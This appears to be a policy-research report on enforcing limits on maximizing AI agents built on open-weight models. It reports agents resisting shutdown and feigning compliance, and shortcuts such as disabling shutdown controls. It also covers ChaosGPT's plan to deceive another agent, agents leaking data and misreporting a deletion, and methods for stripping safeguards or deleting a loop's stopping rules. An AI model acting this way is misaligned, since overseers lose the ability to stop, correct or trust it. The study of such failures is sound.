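# What can be enforced against maximizing AI agents built on open-weight models

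## Open weights, AI agents and the places where a rule could apply

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Most of these models are language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model becomes an agent when ordinary software gives it tools, a memory and repeated turns to act, and whoever sets up that software also chooses the goal. If a legislature required every AI agent to pursue a limited goal and stop on reaching it, a company that runs a model only on its own servers could build the requirement into its service and cut off customers who ignored it. A company that has published its weights could do neither, because the agents built on them run on other people's machines and follow other people's instructions. The rule might still be enforceable by other means, since an agent needs a computer and often a way to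 pay, and there is usually a person behind it whom the law may be able to find.

### What a developer gives away with the weights

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to calculate what text is likely to follow the text so far. Training, the expensive part, finds the weights and produces a file that is as easy to copy as any other file of its size. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. The same list of weights stores a model's fluency in French, its skill at programming and its tendency to refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

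The term "open-weight" is narrower than "open-source". Özcan and colleagues point out that many developers who call a release open withhold the training data or some of the code. An outsider therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but this hardly matters for a rule about agents, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a host the developer has licensed, and customers send it text over the internet. Every request therefore passes through a point where the developer or host can inspect it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that this lets the provider identify its customers, monitor for misuse, enforce its usage policy, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can also publish filters alongside open weights,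 but anyone who has the model can switch them off with almost no effort.

When something goes wrong, a developer can roll back a closed model but can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues made this comparison. A developer can make a model harder to get by removing its own page from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, but people can keep using and sharing the copies they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly treats every open-weight release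 as irreversible, and Özcan and colleagues write of models with "no undo button".

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can take back its level of ability or whatever users later add to it. But a published model does not improve by itself, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months.

### Two routes to an unrestrained agent

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and to keep within the instructions they receive. In this report, "restraint" means a model's tendency to stay within limits, whether it comes from training or from an instruction. Someone who wants an agent without restraint can change the model's weights, or keep the weights and change the instructions and software around them.

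Changing the weights usually means fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen data. The person doing it collects example requests paired with the desired answers, and a training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model is likely to give answers of that kind. Since the model can already read, write and program, this takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They conclude that, generally, enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a defender can only hope to make the work burdensome. Tamper resistance, the effort it takes to remove a safeguard, is therefore a matter of degree. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened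 a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, which standard tests often failed to detect.

The other route needs no training. It uses a scaffold, the ordinary software that makes a model into an agent. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, reads the reply for an action (run this command, open that page), carries the action out, adds the result to the text and prompts the model for the next step. A scaffold that keeps repeating these steps towards a goal is called a goal loop. The same scaffold can serve many models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) used one simple scaffold to run ten different models at a computer's command line.

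The wording and position of instructions can also affect how a model behaves. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which prompts that encouraged a model to act on its own initiative increased covert misbehaviour in some models. In other experiments it reviews, moving an instruction to allow shutdown changed how often models sabotaged the shutdown. Whoever operates an open-weight model writes these instructions and can delete any restraint that exists only in them. A customer of a closed model can also write a scaffold and a reckless goal, but the provider sees the traffic and can stop it.

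### Maximizing and bounded agents

An operator could tell an AI agent with a bank account and a web browser to earn 100 dollars and stop. Another operator could give an agent with the same tools the goal of raising the balance as far as it will go. The first agent is bounded and finishes once it has earned 100 dollars. The second is a maximizing agent, and it has no finishing point because a higher balance always meets its goal better.

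A target figure alone, however, does not make an agent bounded. The standard example, from a footnote in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Bostrom argued that if the agent maximizes expected utility and further effort does not reduce that utility, it will keep testing whether it really has made 32 and keep acquiring resources for more tests. In the bank account example, such an agent maximizes the probability that the balance is at least 100 dollars. Raising that probability from 99 to 99.9 per cent is an improvement, so the agent has a reason to earn a reserve in case a customer demands a refund, and then a second reserve in case the first is not enough.

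An agent is bounded by a level of success that counts as good enough (say, 95 per cent certainty of getting the 100 dollars) or by a cap on its spending or running time. A cap works regardless of what the model computes, as long as the agent cannot bypass it. With an open-weight model, the cap is normally a setting in software that the operator controls.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, used a chess-playing robot to explain why a maximizing agent would resist being switched off. The robot plays no more games once it is off, so by its own measure almost any action that keeps it running is worth taking. More matter and energy would also let it pursue its goal better. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that survival, unchanged goals and resources raise the chances of success for a very wide range of final goals,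 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them even without a survival instinct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, have since proved that, under stated conditions, pursuing a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe once the agent is capable enough, while simple or random behaviour is safe and limiting capability to the right level yields good results.

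Philosophers dispute how much the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they confer unless we know its goals, though the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent, that the agent would pursue it, and that the agent would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help most people, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that language models understand such limits. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would then give every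 living person tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused for the right reasons.

Others object that real models are not single-minded enough to fit the theory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the picture of a model fixed on one narrow goal, because training on human writing leaves it with a wide range of humanlike motives. He still expects some fraction of models' stranger behaviours to be coherent, persistent and destructive. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, a different one each time. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted, which would not be expected from steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critic replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates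 its case* that this technical sense of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. The measure is only a proportion, so a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them are scattered. The models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, were also from the 2025 generation.

These objections are weaker against an agent built on open weights, because they mostly concern goals that a model might pick up by accident in training. A person gives the open-weight agent its goal on purpose, and the scaffold can repeat that goal at every turn, so some of the agent's persistence comes from the software. GPT-4o gave a good answer about cancer, but OpenAI had trained it to answer well. Fine-tuning could change what such a model does while leaving its understanding of the moral point intact.

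Experiments so far show the predicted behaviour in some models and situations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave their ten agents office tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving another team's budget. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. All the tasks had an end point, so the experiment did not test how an agent with an unlimited goal would behave.

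Zhang and colleagues had a simulated person give an agent a decision about its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse that outcome in 26.4 per cent of episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two rates measure different things and should not be compared. The more awkward finding for enforcement is that in 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in conversation but, according to the log of its actions, never took the step it promised or claimed to have taken. Anyone enforcing an order to stop therefore needs to check the machine as well as the agent's answer.

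### Five points of enforcement

Someone trying to keep agents to limited goals could target the weights, their release, the services an agent needs, the person who runs it, or the copies already running.

Enforcement in the weights means that the developer trains restraint into the model and tries to make it hard to remove. This is attractive because every copy of the model would include the restraint. However, the restraint has to withstand people who may want to remove it and have as much time as they like to try.

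The developer's last decision about an open-weight model is whether and how to release it. It can withhold the weights, or offer limited access first and watch what users do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing models for worst-case misuse before release as a priority, including by deliberately retraining them for harm. But one developer's restraint does not bind others. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for such decisions in 2025, and one company could publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thought too dangerous to publish.

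An agent with a bank account depends on the bank. It may also need a rented server, an email address and an account on whatever site it sells through. Each of these services is a chokepoint because its provider can refuse the agent, and refusal works the same way whether the agent's model is open or closed. To refuse, the provider has to recognise that it is dealing with an agent, or at least know who its customer is.

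Use-based law targets the operator. It penalises what people do with a model and does not restrict the model's development or release. Licences attempt something similar by contract, with little success so far. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues recount allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. Courts and police can enforce a statute, but they too must identify the operator and have jurisdiction.

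Stopping a running copy of an agent requires finding the machine it runs on. A company that rents out computers can shut down an agent running on them, but a copy on private hardware may give no sign that it exists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, arguing that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

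The provider of a closed model controls three of these points alone. It can retrain the weights, it can grant or withdraw access, and every authorised copy runs on its own machines or a licensed host's. The agent also depends on the provider's service, so closing one account stops the agent, at least until the operator finds another model. The provider does not control the agent's bank, and it can ban an operator but not fine or imprison one. Its control over the weights is also imperfect if it sells fine-tuning as a service, since researchers have removed safeguards that way too.

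After publication, the developer of an open-weight model does not have sole control over any of the five places where a rule could apply. Companies that host such models for paying customers have some of the control a closed provider has, because they can see the traffic and end the service. But a customer they turn away can take the same weights to another host, or run them at home with adequate hardware.

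## Open-ended goal loops around ordinary models, from Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Anyone who runs an agent's scaffold can remove its spending cap or step limit with a text editor. How much this matters depends on what the model does without the limit. It may stop when it has done enough, carry on, or lose track of the task.

### One goal, many turns

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a proposed action in a fixed format, here a call to run the tests. The scaffold recognises the format as a tool call and runs the tests, three of which fail. It adds the action and the result to a record of the session, which serves as the agent's memory, and sends the record back to the model. The model then outputs a call to read the faulty file.

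In this example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the model edits the file and runs the tests again on the third turn. On the fourth, it replies in plain text that all the tests pass. The loop ends because that reply contains no tool call.

Here the model ended the loop by making no further requests. An operator who wants the agent to continue can have the scaffold ignore that signal and send the goal again. The loop below does this for the agent with a bank account, and "break" marks each place where something outside the model can end the run.

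```
goal   = "Earn 100 dollars."
memory = []

while True:
    if balance() >= 100:            break   # stopping rule
    if cost_so_far() >= 20:         break   # budget
    if len(memory) >= 50:           break   # step limit
    action = model(goal, tools, memory)
    if not owner_approves(action):  break   # human approval
    result = run(action)
    memory.append((action, result))
```

If the operator deletes the four lines with "break" and changes the goal to "Earn as much as you can", the bounded agent becomes a maximizing one. The model appears in a single line, and the edit doesn't change its weights. The operator needs to fine-tune the model only if it refuses the new goal.

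Engineers have their own reasons to keep those lines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that "the signature failure of a naive loop is that it never stops" and recommends several independent exits. Only one counts as success, when a separate check confirms that the agent has met the goal. The others stop the loop when it reaches a cap on steps (typically 20 to 50) or a limit on cost or time, when it hits an error that retrying cannot fix, or when it makes no progress, for instance when the last three outputs are identical. The progress check would not stop a maximizing agent whose balance rises at every step.

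*openJiuwen* (2026), which describes a scaffold for long programming jobs, writes the stopping rule as a formula. After each attempt t, an evaluator Φ returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked", and a separate variable g equals 1 if the agent has reached a hard limit on attempts, time or resources. The run ends at

T = the first t at which Φ(t) ≠ continue or g(t) = 1.

The hard limit in the formula only requires counting, but the evaluator can depend on a model's judgement of whether the work is finished. openJiuwen lets the operator base that decision on the acting agent's own report, an independent assessment or a mixture of the two. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) argues that an agent's own report is weak evidence, since a model can write "DONE" whether or not it has done anything. It proposes that the agent submit a certificate, which an ordinary program checks against the terms of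 the task and a record of what happened.

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming agent, also keeps these controls separate. A user can set a goal such as "all tests pass", and the agent works towards it. According to Anthropic, setting a goal does not change the rules on human approval. In manual mode the agent still asks before any tool call that the user's settings do not already allow, and in automatic mode it can work unattended. The user can therefore remove human approval and keep the stopping rule, or keep human approval and remove the stopping rule.

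### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

The loop became popular in the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT on 30 March. According to Fortune (2023), such programs connected GPT-4 to LangChain, a tool for linking a series of prompts, and to Pinecone, a database in which the model could look up its earlier answers. The model could read only a limited amount of text at once, so without the database it would have lost the early part of a long job.

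At about the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI after noticing that people were trying to use ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for their companies. Belcic and Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a loop of three jobs: carry out a task, create new tasks, and prioritize the list. A language model does the reasoning in all three. Such a loop has no natural end, because the model can keep adding tasks to the list.

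Within days, a user had set up an Auto-GPT agent called ChaosGPT. Fox News listed its five goals: to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The user also turned on Auto-GPT's "continuous mode", which came with a warning that it might "run forever".

According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world when Vice looked was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The agent had searched Google for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It then assigned weapons research to a second agent, running on the older model GPT-3.5, which replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the second agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, it went back to searching Google.

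The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT concluded it would need more power before it could have such a bomb, and that it planned to gain this power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. This recalls the instrumental convergence thesis, but the user had explicitly asked for dominance and manipulation, so the run is poor evidence that a model given a harmless goal would come to seek power. It is better evidence that a stranger could write any goal into the loop and get a model to work on it.

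ChaosGPT's limitations kept it harmless. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* observed that such agents struggled with long-term planning and repeated their own mistakes, and that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons. ChaosGPT also reached its model through OpenAI's official service, so OpenAI could have ended the run by cancelling the user's access, though this proved unnecessary.

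### OpenClaw and the scheduled wake-up

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, who first published it in November 2025 and gave it its present name on 30 January 2026. Users run it on their own computers and talk to it through a messaging service such as Telegram or Discord. By early March more than 240,000 people had bookmarked its code on the software-sharing site GitHub.

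Unlike Auto-GPT, which a user had to start, OpenClaw can also start on its own. A timer, which its developers call the heartbeat, wakes the agent at set intervals and has the model look for work. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* attributes OpenClaw's breakthrough to making this feature a widely available default.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scaffold wakes the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some ways of connecting to Anthropic's models. At each wake-up, it sends the model a standing instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in ordinary language, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code and the scaffold discards the reply. The user can restrict wake-ups to certain hours or turn them off by setting the interval to zero. The agent can rewrite the checklist if the user asks it to.

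The standing instruction includes a restraint, "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats," but the operator can replace the whole instruction by changing one setting. Another setting selects the model for the wake-ups. The documentation's examples include Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, and a very small version of Meta's open-weight Llama that runs on the user's own machine. If Anthropic closed the account of someone running a reckless agent, that person could switch to another model and keep the goal, the memory files and the schedule, though the agent would be only as capable as the new model.

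For many users, the effective limit on how much an agent runs is the bill. A wake-up that sends the full conversation history uses about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers count text), while one that starts a fresh session uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 wake-ups a day, that comes to 4.8 million tokens with the full history and at most 240,000 with fresh sessions. Bankless warned of large bills from agents left on overnight and judged that running models locally was unrealistic for most hobbyists. It was writing about Conway's Automaton, a project that addresses the same limit by requiring agents to earn their own running costs.

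OpenClaw has little built-in protection against endless loops. According to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the general detector, which checks for repeated patterns of tool calls, is off by default. A narrower guard, on by default, ends a run if the agent makes the same call and gets the same result shortly after the scaffold has compressed an overlong history. Both check for repetition, so neither would detect an agent that kept acquiring something new.

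A legislature could require anyone who distributes a scaffold to ship it with a step limit and a budget on by default. Most users leave defaults alone, so this might prevent many accidents. It would not stop an operator who wanted a maximizing agent, because that operator could delete the limits from the code.

### What went wrong in Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of OpenClaw agents in use. Between 2 and 22 February 2026, the team ran six agents on rented virtual machines, each with its own storage, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The team reported eleven case studies of failures and five further attempts that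 the agents mostly resisted.

The conditions were riskier than OpenClaw's developers advise. The agents could run any command, and people other than their owners could talk to them, although Shapira and colleagues note that OpenClaw is not meant for several users at once. They aimed to show that certain failures can happen and did not estimate how often.

One case study dealt directly with loops. A researcher who did not own the agents made four attempts to trap them in one:

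- The researcher asked the agent Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.
- The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor the same file, so that every check caused a change. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and declared the set-up complete.
- Ash and a second agent, Flux, were to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a twin and began publishing its source code, but it sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
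- Ash and Flux were to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. They went on to design a protocol for working together, which nobody had asked for.

Accounts of the fourth attempt conflict. In the February text of Shapira and colleagues, the exchange between two agents ran for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. In the version on the project's website, which links to the message logs, it lasted about an hour, after which the agents ended their own scheduled jobs, although they had no stopping rule. Only the first account would be evidence that agents without a stopping rule can continue for over a week.

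The second attempt is more useful for designing a limit, because the two background programs ran outside the goal loop and a cap on the agent's steps would not have stopped them. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, yet it left the existing processes running and offered to build a larger version. An effective limit would have to apply to the whole machine, including whatever the agent has started there.

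Other failures also came mainly from the scaffold. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction did not define when a message had been dealt with. The team fixed this by restricting the agent to unread mail. Ash told a researcher who was berating it more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but kept responding because the scaffold activated it for each new message and gave it no way to decline.

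A stopping rule would not have helped with the failures that came mainly from the model. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after the stranger claimed to be in a hurry. The agent Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the whole email that contained it. To protect a stranger's secret, Ash wiped its own email program and reported the secret deleted, but the message was still on the email provider's server. These errors in judging whom to obey and what an action will do can occur on the first turn of a loop.

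Some cases belong to both. Researchers asked agents to remember every conversation, and the agents built up ever-growing files without telling their owner. A better model might have foreseen the problem, and a storage limit would have contained it. The study did not run the same tests on the open-weight model and the closed one, so it cannot show which is safer in this scaffold.

It did show a provider controlling an open-weight model. The agent Quinn reached Kimi K2.5 through Moonshot AI's own service, and its answers on subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai broke off with an "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute the errors to the service. An operator running the downloaded weights would not get these errors, but the model would keep any tendency to avoid such subjects that Moonshot had trained into it.

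### Limited goals in long runs

The OpenClaw agents had vague goals and many visitors. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) used a much simpler setup to test whether a language model stops at "enough". The test is based on homeostasis in biology, where a body needs its temperature or blood sugar to stay near a certain value, and too much is as harmful as too little.

In the simplest version, a model had to keep one number near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. At each step the model read the current state, chose how much to consume and received a written score, which fell if the model overshot. The second version had two such numbers. In the third, the model divided ten units between two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns, so a fairly even split was best. In the fourth, the model ate from a food supply that grows back unless too much is eaten.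 Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, went through ten runs of 100 steps on each version.

Both models largely succeeded with a single target, but with two they often did well for a while and then kept increasing one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second quantity at step 31, then 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions kept raising the amount by five until it was consuming 325 at a time. By step 99 the quantity was 10,984 units above its target. In another run, the same model behaved correctly for about 40 steps, then consumed three or four units at almost every step whether or not it needed them, and ended more than 200 above target.

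The test with diminishing returns produced a similar pattern. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving all ten units to the first goal by step 11 and kept doing so until the end, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved results considerably, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105 with the hint.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models look bounded on the surface but are still biased underneath towards maximizing a single thing. Their data may fit another explanation better, that the model started a pattern and kept continuing it. The series rises by five each time, and a model maximizing its score would have stopped, because overshooting lowered the score. In the runaway case, GPT-4o mini also kept the other quantity within about ten units of its target in all the published steps, so it had not stopped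 following targets altogether. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, lists this "self-imitation drift" among its hypotheses, alongside a tendency to fall back on maximization when confused.

Related work supports the imitation hypothesis. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of whether agents keep to their assigned goals, found that all the agents it tested drifted further from the goal in long tasks that required adaptation and put them under adversarial pressure. It linked the drift to the agents' increasing susceptibility to pattern-matching as the session record grew.

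The remedy for an agent that overshoots depends on the cause, even if the financial effect on the operator is much the same. If the agent is imitating a pattern in its own record, starting each step with a fresh record should help, because there is no pattern to continue. If training has given models a general tendency to seek more, a fresh record would not remove it.

The evidence is limited in other ways. BioBlue presents selected runs to illustrate kinds of failure and gives no overall failure rate. The two models were small and are now old, and neither is open-weight. The agents also could not finish early, because every run lasted 100 steps.

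### Telling an agent when it has enough

A law could require operators to write bounded goals, such as "earn 100 dollars, then stop", but Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that this could fail for an ideal maximizer. Suppose the agent has its 100 dollars but is only 90 per cent sure that the money is safely there, and each further precaution halves the remaining doubt. The first precaution adds 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. The gain never reaches zero, so the ideal maximizer never stops. If the goal deducts one percentage point for each precaution, the agent stops after the third, because the fourth would add only 0.625. If the goal is "be 95 per cent sure", it stops after the first.

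Ordinary language models do not usually behave like the ideal maximizer. Ash checked its files for three minutes and was satisfied, and the models in BioBlue mostly managed a single target. For a simple task with a clear end, the goal text is often enough. But engineers see agents carry on regardless often enough to have named the problem. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as a case where the agent has produced its final answer but continues to reason or call tools. That definition covers both pointless extra steps and deliberate efforts to secure a result. A direct test of Bostrom's argument would have to give an agent a completed task, an open budget and the means to make the result more secure, and none of the experiments described here provided all three.

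The goal text fails more clearly when it limits an amount but not a length of time. "Keep the balance at 100 dollars" limits the money but has no end. "Answer my email" has no end either, and OpenClaw's wake-ups exist to serve standing goals like these. BioBlue's two-target test suggests that a standing goal becomes harder to respect as soon as a second one is added.

A target that the agent can revise also does little to limit it. In slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and co-workers, cited by Pihlakas and colleagues, language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bets. OpenClaw agents can edit the files that hold their instructions, and other people may be able to edit those files too. One researcher in the *Agents of Chaos* study persuaded the agent Ash to keep a link to a shared "constitution" in its memory file and later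 added new duties to the document. Ash refused about half the time, but after the researcher reworded the duties, it complied in every case and sent another agent emails meant to make that agent shut down.

### Agents that stall

Many people who have used such agents would find it strange to worry about runaway accumulation, because their agents can barely finish a job. Shapira and colleagues found that their agents frequently got stuck during installation, and that scheduled tasks often failed to run until an update on 10 February. OpenClaw lets an agent write itself a list of next steps and work through it at each wake-up, but the agents rarely did so. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently.

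Longer runs also support the sceptic's case. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine over more than 20 million tokens per run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course, for example because it forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. Agents this unreliable are not going to take over the economy. Agents without a task don't seem to seek resources either. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) ran models in a loop with no goal and found three habits, none of which was collecting money or computing power. Depending on the model, the agents produced projects, investigated their own workings, or built abstract theories.

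This view is largely right about the models of 2023 to 2025, but it is a poor reason to leave maximizing agents alone, because the failures it relies on are the ones developers are working hardest to remove. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested whether recent models would keep maximizing the profits of a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market when pressured to drift from that goal. They held to it well, and many drifted only when the session began with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. OpenClaw users mix records in much the same way when they let a cheap model handle the wake-ups in the same session as a stronger one.

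The scaffold can also supply some of the persistence that a model lacks. An agent that stalls gets another turn half an hour later and reads the same checklist, even if it got confused in the last session. The operator can also start every wake-up with a fresh session, which clears away the long record in which drift develops. The agent then keeps its goal but remembers only what it has saved to its files, so it may repeat some mistakes.

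## Tamper-resistant training and the tests in TamperBench

An operator can delete any limit in a scaffold, but a developer might be able to build a limit into the weights that withstands retraining. Researchers have mostly tried this with refusals of harmful requests. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after a wide range of attacks on its weights and is still useful. The definition requires usefulness because a developer could make any model safe by overwriting its weights with random numbers.

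### How quickly refusals disappear

Ordinary refusal training offers little protection. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial retraining has consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. Other methods remove refusals without retraining.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program that removes safeguards from AI models, said he had removed them from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). By his count, people had used the program to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times.

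Some companies sell the result. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a start-up, Abliteration, that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards a month after the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the original. Abliteration's models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so the company in effect decides which requests they refuse.

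*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face associated with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original stripped models (models with their safeguards removed) and 8,164 held compressed copies, so the number of distinct models is smaller. A search of GitHub also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended a stripped model or had one as the default. Many people therefore run these models without having removed the safeguards themselves.

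### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed that developers rehearse the attack during training. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, since anyone who could afford a large share of the original training cost could train an unprotected model from scratch. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has a safeguard and repeats four operations:

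1. Retrain a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Score the copy. For refusals, the score compares how likely the copy is to refuse a harmful request with how likely it is to comply.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would improve the score, and make that change to the original weights.
4. In the same adjustment, correct the original for any loss of ordinary ability.

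The quantity that TAR minimises is

L(θ) = λ₁ · E[S(a(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a, and E for the average over the simulated attacks. S is low when the attacked model still refuses. R is low when the model predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and ability. TAR thus trains a useful model that still refuses after an attack.

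The third operation is an approximation, because tracing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole attack may not be feasible. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose it moves one weight from 2.0 to 2.3, and the attacked copy would refuse more often at 2.2. TAR lowers the original weight by 0.1, to 1.9, on the assumption that the next attack will again add 0.3 to reach 2.2. A different attack may add a different amount, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that resistance varied when an attack differed from those they had rehearsed.

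TAR did best at suppressing knowledge related to weapons. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing yields 25 per cent, the unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5 per cent. After TAR and then up to 26 kinds of retraining, it averaged 35.2 per cent, whereas with the best rival method the score rose back to 61.3 per cent. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

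TAR had only a small effect on refusals. After retraining, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time on the ordinary model and between 62 and 64 per cent on the TAR model (the paper gives two figures). The TAR model's rating for conversation also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A limit on an agent's goals would concern its behaviour, so the refusal result is the more relevant of the two.

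Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested the stronger claim about weapons knowledge. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining. Qi and colleagues used the original code to run three of the original 1,000-step attacks on the released model, five times each, with a different random element in every run. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45 per cent. In the repeat runs, the best result for each attack exceeded 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model. A defence should be judged by the best run because an attacker can make five attempts and keep the best one. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

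Qi and colleagues also found damage that the original tests had missed. The protected model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent. It also complied more often than the unprotected model with harmful requests unrelated to biology, possibly because the new training had overwritten some of its earlier training to refuse.

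### SEAM: making the attack ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes SEAM, a method that is supposed to make a model lose its general ability if an attacker retrains it for harmful purposes.

This works through gradients. A gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move for the error on some text to rise fastest, and training moves them the opposite way. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_o the gradient for ordinary tasks. A harmful retraining step of size η moves the weights by −η·g_h, which changes the error on ordinary tasks by roughly

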